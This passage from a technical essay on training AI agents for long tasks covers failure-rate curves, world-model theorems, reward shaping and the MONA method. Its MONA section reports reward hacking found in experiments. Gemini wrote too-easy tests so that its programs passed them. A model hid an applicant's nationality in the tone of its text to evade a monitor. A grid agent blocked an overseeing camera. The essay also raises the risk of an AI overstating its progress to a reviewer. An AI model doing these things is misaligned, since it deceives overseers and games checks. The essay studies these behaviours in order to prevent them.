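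He tentatively concluded that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", because the exponential fit is what we would expect if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failure at any one made the whole task fail. But the recovery formula is also exponential in $T$. If an agent recovers from 90% of its setbacks, its success curve has the same shape as that of an agent that never recovers, with a half-life ten times as long. A constant failure rate therefore shows only that $e(1-r)$ stays the same through a task, not how much of the agent's reliability comes from recovery.

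Ord used human results as a comparison. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded over 20% of the time. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern, because the strongest people account for most of the successes on long tasks.

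Kwa and colleagues have more direct evidence on recovery, because they read the records of failed runs. They compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model, and saw that the later model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one repeated actions that had already failed. They also saw agents struggle in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to seek out information. This is a qualitative reading of a small sample, but it describes what the agents did after a setback, which the success curve does not show.

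The constant rate itself has since come into doubt. Kwa and colleagues found that the lengths for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, while Ord's model predicts about three times. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to the same data:

$$S(t) = \exp\bigl(-(t/s)^k\bigr)$$

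Here $s$ sets the scale and $k$ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant when $k=1$, falls as the task goes on when $k<1$, and rises when $k>1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At $k=0.6$, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of some length would succeed about 35% of the time on tasks twice as long, compared with 25% under Ord's original model. These estimates suggest that agents that get through the early part of a task become less likely to fail later, as one would expect if they were settling in or correcting their errors.

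That reading depends on treating a long task as a short one that continued. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve can't support it, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, failures on the hard ones lower the curve early and the easy ones keep it higher later. The overall failure rate then seems to fall even if the risk is constant within every task, as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that the usual curves are compatible even with a risk that rises within each task, if tasks differ enough.

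Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk of failure per minute changes as the task goes on. If the risk is constant, succeeding in both of two tries is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the risk falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long, because the extra minutes are safer, and if it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose results clearly showed a falling risk. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five strongest models pointed to a rising risk. The newer release is less clear. Nine of its ten strongest models showed a rising risk in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human time was estimated rather than measured. A separate analysis that Zhao cites also suggests a rising risk. It found that the task length at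 which four runs all succeed was about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which one does, whereas a constant risk would make it four times shorter.

These results depend on Zhao's assumptions, including that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. The data cannot verify either of these. If long tasks are harder per minute for an AI, the results would look the same even if the risk during any one task never changed. Zhao also cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This would be expected if an agent mostly either can or cannot do a given task, and random setbacks matter less than the basic formula assumes.

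*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents in business decision-making, also reports that the risk of failure accelerates as agents work, and that they can collapse within as few as sixteen self-directed steps. It measured a mean reliability of 61% per step and projected 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. A single agent with that reliability would finish 8 steps only about 2% of the time ($0.61^8$), so the projections presumably average over agents or tasks with very different success rates. Such an average falls more slowly than a typical agent's success rate.

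None of these studies measures $r$. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors. Researchers could then measure directly how often an agent recovers and whether it gets worse at recovering as a task goes on.

### Steps, surprises and dependence

Length alone is a poor guide to whether a task rewards correcting course. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), separates the number of decisions a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once and from memory that lasts between sessions. This distinction removes some confusion, but two tasks that need the same number of decisions can still differ in how many surprises they contain, how much later steps depend on earlier ones, and whether the work splits into independent parts.

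Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes a million single-digit multiplications, and one slip can make the answer wrong. Although the task is long and its steps depend heavily on one another, it needs no steering, because the method taught in school covers every case and nothing unexpected happens. An agent can fail by making arithmetic errors, but training would correct that by making the agent more accurate.

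Suppose an agent has to get a doctor to confirm a dosage within a few minutes. The doctor doesn't answer her pager, and the ward staff say she is in surgery, so the agent reaches a colleague through the switchboard, who confirms the dose. The task has only three steps, but an agent that follows a fixed script fails at the first. If half of such steps bring a setback, an agent that never recovers succeeds about 13% of the time over three steps, while one that recovers from 90% of setbacks succeeds about 86% of the time. The contrast is almost the same over 100 steps with a 2% setback rate.

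| Task | Steps | Surprises | Later steps depend on earlier ones | Reward for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 1,000-digit numbers | about a million | none | heavily | none |
| Translating 500 unrelated product labels | 500 | few | hardly | little |
| Confirming a dose | 3 | several | yes | strong |
| Repairing software | dozens | many | yes | strong |

The 500 product labels are independent, so an error in one doesn't affect the others. If a checker scores each label separately, the work amounts to 500 short episodes, however long the job takes. If the agent is rewarded only for getting all 500 right, the work becomes a chain of 500 steps in which any mistake loses the reward. The scoring design alone creates this dependence between the labels.

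Splitting a task into parts can also replace recovery. If the 100-step task with a 2% setback rate is divided into ten parts of ten steps, with a check after each, an agent that never recovers finishes each part 82% of the time. If it can restart a failed part from the last check, it completes the whole task in an average of about twelve attempts at parts. Without the checks, it would need an average of between seven and eight attempts at the whole task. If each part is its own training episode, recovery raises the success rate by a factor of 1.2, compared with 6.2 for the undivided task.

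The software around the model can also recover from setbacks. It runs the model's tools, saves its notes, and often retries failed actions automatically. Chen and colleagues call this software the harness and report that a better one lets the same model complete longer tasks. If the harness restarts a crashed server by itself, every policy benefits equally, so the reward doesn't train the model to do it.

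METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. In its collection, tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder and to contain more things that can go wrong. Agents succeed less often on these longer tasks, but it's unclear from the results how much of the drop comes from the number of steps and how much from the number of surprises.

### What deep goals require an agent to know

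To recover from a setback, an agent usually has to choose actions based on what it expects them to do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents able to meet a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how their environment responds to actions. The paper calls this knowledge a world model and formally defines it as an estimate of the probability of each possible next situation, given any current situation and action.

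The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and acts to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting the key, then opening the door, then switching on the light, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ compares it with the best possible agent, so that $\delta = 0.1$ means that it achieves every goal up to depth $n$ with at least 90% of the best agent's probability. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can extract an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each true probability $P$ with an error of at most

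$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that works half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, which achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error in the agent's model is at most 0.25 at depth $n = 10$, 0.075 at $n = 100$ and 0.024 at $n = 1{,}000$. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,000 must still have a model accurate to about 0.07.

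The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it chooses. For example, the agent might have to commit to a lever opening a gate either more than 60 times in 100 pulls or 60 times or fewer. A competent agent's choice shows whether it "expects" a success rate above or below about 60%, and changing the threshold narrows the estimate. Longer sequences allow finer distinctions, so the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the depth, much as a poll becomes more accurate with more respondents.

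A second theorem exempts myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect myopic agent need not contain any usable information about the environment's transition probabilities, because its behaviour is compatible with every value between 0 and 1. The requirement to know how the world works therefore begins with goals of more than one step, and it grows as the goals involve more steps.

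They also tested the method on small agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the extracted models were still accurate on average. The error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

This supports part of the selection argument. An agent that reliably gets past obstacles on the way to many different deep goals can't be relying on habit alone, because its behaviour encodes the effects of its actions. But the result does not establish persistent steering. The policy contains this information, though the agent may not use it to plan. The goals also come from outside, so people can redirect the agent the theorem describes by giving it a new goal. Depth is measured in sub-goals, not steps, and the proof requires competence at a whole family of goals. An agent that had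 learned a single thousand-step routine would therefore not meet the theorem's conditions, which fits Christiano's view that variety matters more than length.

The bound is also weak for rare events. If a setback happens once in a thousand steps, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 100$ could misestimate its probability by nearly five times the true value. So competence at deep goals doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned anything about the rare setbacks that eventually occur in a long task.

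The original proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and agents that always act the same way in the same situation. Language-model agents meet neither condition, since they see a few files at a time and sample their words from a distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments, randomised agents and less general agents, although the world models that an observer can extract from randomised agents are less accurate.

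### Planning in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows, because complex systems become unpredictable. On this view, even if longer goals require better knowledge of the world, an agent with better knowledge won't necessarily gain more and more from planning further ahead. Their main example is weather forecasting, where elaborate models easily beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage fades until nobody can do much better than the seasonal average.

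Barak and Edelman also cite scores that Swedish men received in tests for military service. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If success in long-range decisions depended on raw cognitive ability, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. The evidence is indirect, since boards choose executives for many qualities that the tests don't measure.

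Critics of the essay replied that real systems, unlike the weather, need not settle into an average state. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without levelling off, so an early advantage can compound. Small differences in foresight can also be decisive, as when one army can predict the weather a day further ahead than its enemy. Barak answered that simple rules capture the predictable part of the future well, including steady growth, and that complicated strategies are more sensitive to noise. He thought a business could sacrifice profit for growth but would still need to make some measurable progress along the way.

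This dispute concerns much longer time scales than those of present training. Barak and Edelman count writing software to a specification as a short-term goal, and reserve "long-term" for plans comparable to running a company or a country for years. Their view is compatible with an agent that persistently pursues its goal through a 500-step repair.

Their argument also applies much more to planning than to recovery. Planning lowers the setback rate per step, $e$, because an agent that foresees trouble can avoid it, while recovery raises $r$, the share of setbacks the agent recovers from. Suppose the world is so unpredictable that even the best foresight only halves the 2% setback rate. An agent that relies on foresight alone then finishes 37% of 100-step tasks, compared with 82% for an agent with no foresight that recovers from 90% of its setbacks. Unpredictability therefore leaves a large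 reward for responding to events. It is also why Soares thinks an agent can't work out a complete plan in advance. An agent can respond to events without looking far ahead, by repeatedly checking where it is and taking the next sensible step toward the outcome.

That advantage disappears if the agent cannot tell that something has gone wrong. The messy environments in METR's failed runs gave no clear feedback, so $r$ is probably low there, no matter how long the task is or how many surprises it contains.

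## Final rewards, step-by-step rewards and short-horizon training

In the calculations so far, an agent earned reward only by finishing, so it had to get past any setbacks on the way. A trainer can also score the steps in between. If those scores are good enough, the highest-scoring next step is always the right one, even after a setback, and the agent can reach the outcome without ever giving up a reward now for a larger one later. Real scores are often not that good, and a small example shows what happens then.

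### An agent and a wall

In a simple example, an agent moves on a grid one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Its goal is four squares east of its start. A north-south wall five squares long, centred on the direct route, stands two squares east of the start, so the shortest path takes ten moves. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 moves.

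The trainer adds a bonus for progress. A move that shortens the straight-line distance by a square earns 1 point, a move that lengthens it costs 1 point, and walking into the wall earns nothing. (Straight-line distance here means the number of moves the trip would take if the wall weren't there.)

Suppose training uses a one-step horizon, so each move gets credit only for its own bonus. The agent moves east, earns a point and reaches the wall. The middle column of this table gives the bonus for each possible next move.

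| Move at the wall | Bonus by straight-line distance | Bonus by length of the open path |
|---|---|---|
| East, into the wall | 0 | 0 |
| North or south, along the wall | −1 | +1 |
| West, back to the start | −1 | −1 |

Pushing against the wall scores best, so the agent stays there. The 10 points for arriving don't affect its choice because they are more than one step away.

Suppose training keeps the same bonuses but credits each move with all the rewards that follow it in the episode. The ten-move detour earns 1 point for the move up to the wall, loses 3 along it and gains 6 on the way to the goal, for a total of 4. Every other route to the goal also earns 4 in bonuses, because each move away from the goal requires a move back. The detour therefore doesn't reduce the agent's total bonus, and an agent that stays at the wall misses the 10 points for reaching the goal. Once some attempts get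 round the wall, training strengthens the moves that took the agent there, and it learns to go round as James's frog does.

Counting from the wall, the detour's bonuses add up to −3 after three moves, 0 after six and +1 after seven. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the wall only if its optimization horizon is at least seven moves.

In the last version, the trainer measures distance along the shortest open path instead of through the wall. As the right-hand column shows, every move on the detour now earns a point, including the first move along the wall. An agent trained to look one step ahead takes the detour directly, even though its training never credits a move with any later consequence, because the designer worked out the route beforehand and built it into the bonus.

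That agent's internal computation need not be simple. If the wall moves between episodes and the designer recalculates the bonus each time, the agent has to judge from what it sees which move will earn a point, and a neural network might do that by finding the route itself. One-step training removes the reward for accepting a loss now to gain later, but knowing where a path leads can still help the agent choose its next move.

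All three agents receive a score on every move, so frequent reward does not by itself remove the need for steering. It removes that need only if the scores already account for the obstacles. Otherwise the result depends on how far ahead training counts rewards and how the scores affect the agent while it is still learning.

### The potential-based rule

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a trainer can safely add. They start from a potential, written $\Phi(s)$, which is a number that the designer assigns to each situation $s$. In the wall example it is minus the straight-line distance, so it rises toward the goal and equals 0 there. The bonus for going from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

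$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, take an episode with decisions $1$ to $T$ that begins in $s_1$ and ends in $s_{T+1}$. Adding the bonus to each reward $r_t$ gives a total of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\bigl[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\;+\;\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

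The potentials of intermediate states cancel when the bonuses are added up. The bonus for the first decision contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_2)$, the bonus for the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_2)$, and later potentials cancel in the same way. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the bonuses add the same constant to every policy's score and don't change the ranking.

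The condition about endings matters when an episode stops at a time limit. An agent still at the wall after 50 moves has a potential of −3. The rule resets this to 0, which gives the agent a final bonus of 3. Its bonuses then total 4, the same as for the agent that walked round, which earns 14 in all. Their total rewards differ by the 10 points for arriving, as they would without bonuses.

The discount in the formula also matters. If the trainer discounted rewards but based them on the plain difference in distance, a step forward would add 1 to the agent's total reward and the step back would subtract only 0.99 after discounting, so each round trip would slightly increase the total.

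The same cancellation applies from the middle of an episode. For every action $a$ available in situation $s$, the bonus lowers the expected total reward after taking it by $\Phi(s)$, so each action's advantage stays the same. A learner that knew the true advantages would make identical updates with or without the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in at least some environments. Suppose there is no discount. If two routes between the same two situations give different total bonuses, an environment can be built in which the original reward slightly favours one route but the bonus makes the other better. If all routes between the same two situations give the same total, then the total bonus from a fixed starting point to each situation is a potential, and the bonus for each step is the change in that potential. Some other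 changes to the reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies.

### What a potential changes

If the best policy stays the same, the bonus can help only while the agent is learning. Some methods keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward to expect after each action in each situation. For these methods, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but starts with its Q-values set by the potential, so the bonus acts as an initial guess about which situations are good.

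At the wall, straight-line distance gives the agent a wrong first guess, that a move north is worse than standing still, and the agent has to try the move often enough to correct it. Such a bonus could slow learning, even though the agent takes the detour either way once it has finished learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on how the potential relates to the learner's initial estimates and to the environment's own reward. They propose adding a constant to every potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lowering every potential by 100 raises each bonus along the way by 1. This changes how attractive an untried action looks next to a familiar one, but keeps the situations in the same order from worse to better.

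For language models, a potential-based bonus can have no effect. Common methods credit every action in an attempt with the attempt's total reward minus a group average. All attempts in the group start from the same prompt, so the bonus adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the average removes it. The bonus can affect such training only if the algorithm credits each action with the rewards that follow it. With no discount, an action at step $t$ then receives the later rewards minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential serves as a separate baseline for each point in the attempt. A good potential makes the updates less noisy without changing them on average.

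So a trainer who uses potential-based shaping and credits the whole episode still selects for the detour. The bonuses may help the agent learn it sooner, but the agent is still rewarded for accepting an early loss to reach the goal.

### Circling and giving up

Most trainers don't check whether their bonuses form a potential, and the resulting mistakes can persist. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts that the agent rode around its starting point in circles with radii of 20 to 50 metres. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the rider gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap, and is rewarded for it on every lap. If the goal were 1,000 metres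 away, 17 laps would earn as much as the whole trip.

The wall example goes wrong in the same way if the trainer drops the penalty for moving away. Over 50 moves, the agent then scores highest by stepping back and forth 20 times and using the last ten moves to reach the goal. This earns 37 points, while going there directly earns 17. Restoring the penalty turns the bonus back into a potential difference, so every closed loop earns exactly 0. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

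An agent that exploits a step-by-step bonus can steer just as persistently as one that heads for the goal. A rider that circles to collect the bonus completes more laps if it recovers from wobbles, so the reward strengthens recovery, just as a final reward does on a long task. The bonus determines which outcome the agent keeps returning to. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that training favours an agent that seeks anything correlated with its own selection. Each extra bonus adds another such correlate, and some of them have little to do with the task.

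A cost on each step, like the 0.01 in Farquhar and colleagues' grid world, works in the opposite direction. If the agent can also end the episode itself, as a language-model agent does when it declares a job finished, the cost can make quitting the best choice. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent still succeeds, $n$ the number of further steps it expects to take and $c$ the cost of a step, with a reward of 1 for success. Carrying on beats quitting only if

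$$p > c\,n$$

Suppose that a coding agent earns a reward of 1 for success and meets a setback that would take 50 more steps to fix, with a 40% chance of success. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the expected return is $0.40 - 0.50 = -0.10$ for continuing and 0 for quitting. Training would therefore reinforce giving up in a situation where, without the penalty, continuing would be better. On a 100-step task, the penalty cancels the entire reward, so even a highly skilled agent cannot do better than quitting immediately. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, continuing after the same setback would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 5%. This problem does not arise in a grid world where the agent cannot stop early.

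### Scoring the steps of a language model

In software repair and research tasks, nobody knows in advance which steps lead to success, so trainers build a model to estimate it. This process reward model is a neural network that scores the individual steps of an attempt. It can learn from people or other models that label each step as good or bad, but much recent work derives the scores from outcomes instead.

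The most direct way to score a single turn is to continue the attempt many times from just before it and just after it. Suppose a trainer stops a coding agent before turn 30 and lets it finish ten times from that point, and four runs succeed. From just after turn 30, seven of ten succeed. The estimated chance of success has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, so the turn gets a score of +0.3. The chance of success is the potential here, and the score is a difference of potentials. Ten continuations from every turn of a 64-turn repair would take about 20,000 extra turns, roughly 320 times as many as the repair itself, so trainers teach a network to predict the result instead.

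Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, survey several ways of doing so. Choudhury (2025) uses sampled continuations as the targets from which the network learns. AgentPRM, which Xi and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates an agent's actions by their promise and by the progress they make toward the goal. It uses temporal-difference learning, which trains the network's estimate at one step to agree with its estimate at the next, and the last estimate to agree with the actual result. Information about success thereby spreads backward without extra continuations. Other methods infer step scores from labels of success and failure, or from comparisons between whole attempts. (Methods that redistribute a final reward after the attempt are a matter for the next section.)

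Rewarding promise and rewarding progress create different incentives if a trainer simply adds up the rewards from each turn. An agent rewarded for progress receives a total equal to its final chance of success minus its initial one. An agent rewarded on every turn for promise would benefit from reaching a 90% chance of success and staying there, since ten idle turns would earn it 9 points and finishing would stop the rewards.

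Wang and colleagues had the agent score itself. Before each action, the model writes a short assessment of whether the attempt is on track, and the training software converts this into +0.1, 0 or −0.1. The sum of these scores is added to the environment's reward, which is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bonus is not potential-based, and ten favourable assessments are worth as much as completing the task, so a model that learned to praise itself could earn a high reward without making progress. To limit this, they kept the weight of the scores at 0 for the first 40 training steps, raised it to 1 by step 50, held it there until step 70 and lowered it toward 0 by step 80. They explain that a permanent bonus would pull the final policy away from the real objective.

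They tested the method in three text environments that simulate household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba.

| Training | Chores | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 86.7% | 59.3% | 71.9% |
| The same, with written self-assessments before each action | 91.4% | 62.6% | 77.3% |
| The same, with self-assessments also counted as reward | 96.9% | 65.0% | 78.1% |

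Writing the assessments accounted for nearly half of the gain on chores, more than half on science and most of it on shopping. Counting the assessments as reward added another 5.5, 2.4 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. The extra reward helped, but the table doesn't show that the agents needed it.

The method also shows how step-by-step scoring can leave the optimization horizon unchanged. The algorithm adds all the self-assessments into one total and gives every action in the attempt the same credit, so training still works on the whole episode. With this crediting, a true potential-based bonus would have cancelled out, so any help from the extra reward had to come from a bonus that could also mislead the agent.

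Step-by-step scores derived from outcomes mostly favour the same behaviour as the final reward. If a coding agent weakens a test at turn 5 so that its program passes at turn 60, continuations from turn 6 succeed more often, so turn 5 gets a high score. An accurate process reward model would therefore reward the cheat earlier than a final reward does. Even one-step training on these scores would favour the cheat, just as the bonus based on the open path led a short-sighted agent round the wall.

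### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent multi-step reward hacking in cases where nobody would notice it. In this kind of cheating, an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. For example, an agent might weaken a test and then exploit the weakness.

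Under MONA, training credits each action only with what the agent earns at that step:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\,\bigl[r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge this without seeing what happens next. In the wall example, an overseer who knows about the wall approves of the moves along it, so the agent takes the detour. If the overseer sees only the straight-line distance, the agent stays put. The agent will not learn a route that the overseer doesn't recognize as good.

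Farquhar and colleagues used a diagram of causes and effects to analyse the agent's incentives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later situations and rewards, and those rewards all count toward the objective for that action, so the agent has an incentive to influence them all. Under MONA, the diagram has no path from an action through later situations to that action's objective. The agent still has an incentive to influence its immediate situation and the approval itself, so it might learn to persuade the overseer that a poor action is a good one.

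Both methods used the same rewards to train agents in three environments. In two of the environments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps.

In the programming task described earlier, the model writes tests and then a program. Ordinary training counted the program's reward toward the test-writing step, so the model was rewarded for writing easy tests. It learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward rose, but it scored poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and did better on the separate tests. One limitation of this evidence is that Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write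 an incorrect solution. They think this affected what it explored.

In the other two-step task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, so it was using that information. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant with almost no spare income as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that the same finances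 in an English applicant called for "careful consideration". The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on its decisions.

This result is harder to interpret because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. They suspect that Gemini's earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality openly, so that hiding it was easier to learn. The hiding did not require the monitor's penalty, but it did require credit for the second step, since MONA gave its model no incentive to pass the information along.

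The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is the grid world in which the agent pushes a block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can score with both blocks. Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimization horizon and found that longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. They also added noise to the approval. When approval was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with heavy noise they found a horizon at which it succeeded without blocking the camera. When they started from a policy that already blocked the camera, training with MONA removed that behaviour.

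### What MONA gives up

MONA agents earn less measured reward, almost by definition, because training doesn't optimise the total. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the possible loss with Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it beforehand, so a MONA agent would have had little chance to learn it.

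One-step training can nevertheless do better than copying an expert. Farquhar and colleagues proved that it finds the best policy if the approval equals the true value of each situation under that policy, which is why the bonus based on the open path works in the wall example. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each situation, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next action given that the expert takes over afterwards, and the expert's own action is one of its choices.

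How much safety remains depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. It is safest, but most restrictive, to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task themselves. An overseer who judges whether an action looks useful for the agent's own further work allows more, because people can recognise many good plans that they couldn't have produced. Approval based on what happens when someone carries on from the agent's action comes close to ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan task, the researchers tried this last kind of approval, with a frozen copy of the model making the decision. The agent soon learned to encode the nationality for the frozen copy to pick up. Process reward models that learn from continuations have the same weakness.

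Trainers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. The agent then optimises the reward over the next few steps, with approval standing in for everything after that. A longer horizon usually brings more capability and more room for cheating, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent could also stumble into the first half of a cheat by luck. MONA removes the reward for setting up a cheat, but it does not guarantee that no cheating will happen.

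MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that checks for the known test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually still notice and fix reward hacking, and the method reduces performance.

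The evidence has other limits. Two of the three environments last only two steps, far from the 64 turns of a software repair. A fourth environment, a series of auctions between two agents, was inconclusive because the agents didn't settle into the collusion the researchers expected under ordinary training. The researchers later reported that in early versions of the programming task the model rarely tried to cheat and learned safe behaviour under both methods, so MONA matters when the model is likely to discover a cheat during training.

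*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies what happens when the approval is imperfect. It replaces the approval with two simple statistical models, one predicting whether a move leads to the intended behaviour and the other whether it leads to cheating, and uses the difference between their predictions as the reward. The table compares the best result with the figures for neural-network agents that Farquhar and colleagues had released.

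| Training in Camera Dropbox | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

We can't conclude much from the absence of cheating in the bottom row. Heath trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The original work supports safety with a perfect overseer, but Heath's experiment does show that learning a useful overseer is a separate problem.

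### Rating a six-month task by the hour

Ryan Greenblatt made an earlier proposal along these lines in the discussion under Soares's post. He imagined training an AI to pursue objectives that take six months by having a person review each one-hour stretch of its work and rate how good its actions seemed for the long-term objective. Work on the project could continue toward the same outcome for months, because the reviewer would approve of sensible responses to setbacks. But training would reward the AI for producing an hour's work that looks good to the reviewer.

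Greenblatt thought the feedback would probably differ considerably from the best way to achieve the six-month objective, and in ways that made danger less likely. He thought an AI trained this way was far more likely to want the reviewer to think its actions would have good consequences, or to want something else, than to want the long-term outcome. This training is close to MONA with a one-hour step. It shares the weakness that the AI can gain by misleading the reviewer within the hour, for example by writing a progress report that overstates the quality of its work.

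It is less clear whether an AI trained this way could compete with one trained on final results. Greenblatt considered it unproven, though consistent, that systems that only satisfy local judgements will never achieve long-run outcomes without an immense loss of performance. He noted that feedback can differ a great deal from the ideal without making the system much worse. Soares's argument gives more reason for doubt, since he expects that succeeding at a long task requires something that steers toward its end. The two views differ on how much of the steering a reviewer can supply. On a routine engineering project, an experienced reviewer can probably tell whether an hour was well spent. In research, an hour of strange work may turn out to be useful only months later, and the reviewer would discourage the moves that Farquhar and colleagues worry about losing.

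Greenblatt also argued that training mostly on long-run feedback is very expensive even for tasks of about two hours, let alone six months. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, so hourly reviews give a trainer about 1,040 scores per project instead of the one score that outcome training gives. If each review takes five minutes, the reviewer spends about 87 hours on the project, but the first scores arrive on the first day instead of after six months.

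Nobody in this dispute had results from tasks of that length, and later experiments don't provide them either. Farquhar and colleagues tested short tasks, and Heath's learned overseer failed mainly because it had too little training. Wang and colleagues' results hint that developers may prefer to use step scores as a temporary aid and finish training on the final reward, as their best agents did, but the final reward was easy to obtain in those environments.

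The cost argument also depends on how fast the agent works. A software project that takes people six months might take an agent a few days. Developers could then run many complete attempts and score the finished products, which would give them less reason to use hourly reviews. Process feedback would keep its cost advantage for clinical trials and sales campaigns, which can't be sped up in the same way because patients and customers respond at their own pace.

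## How one final reward is spread over many decisions

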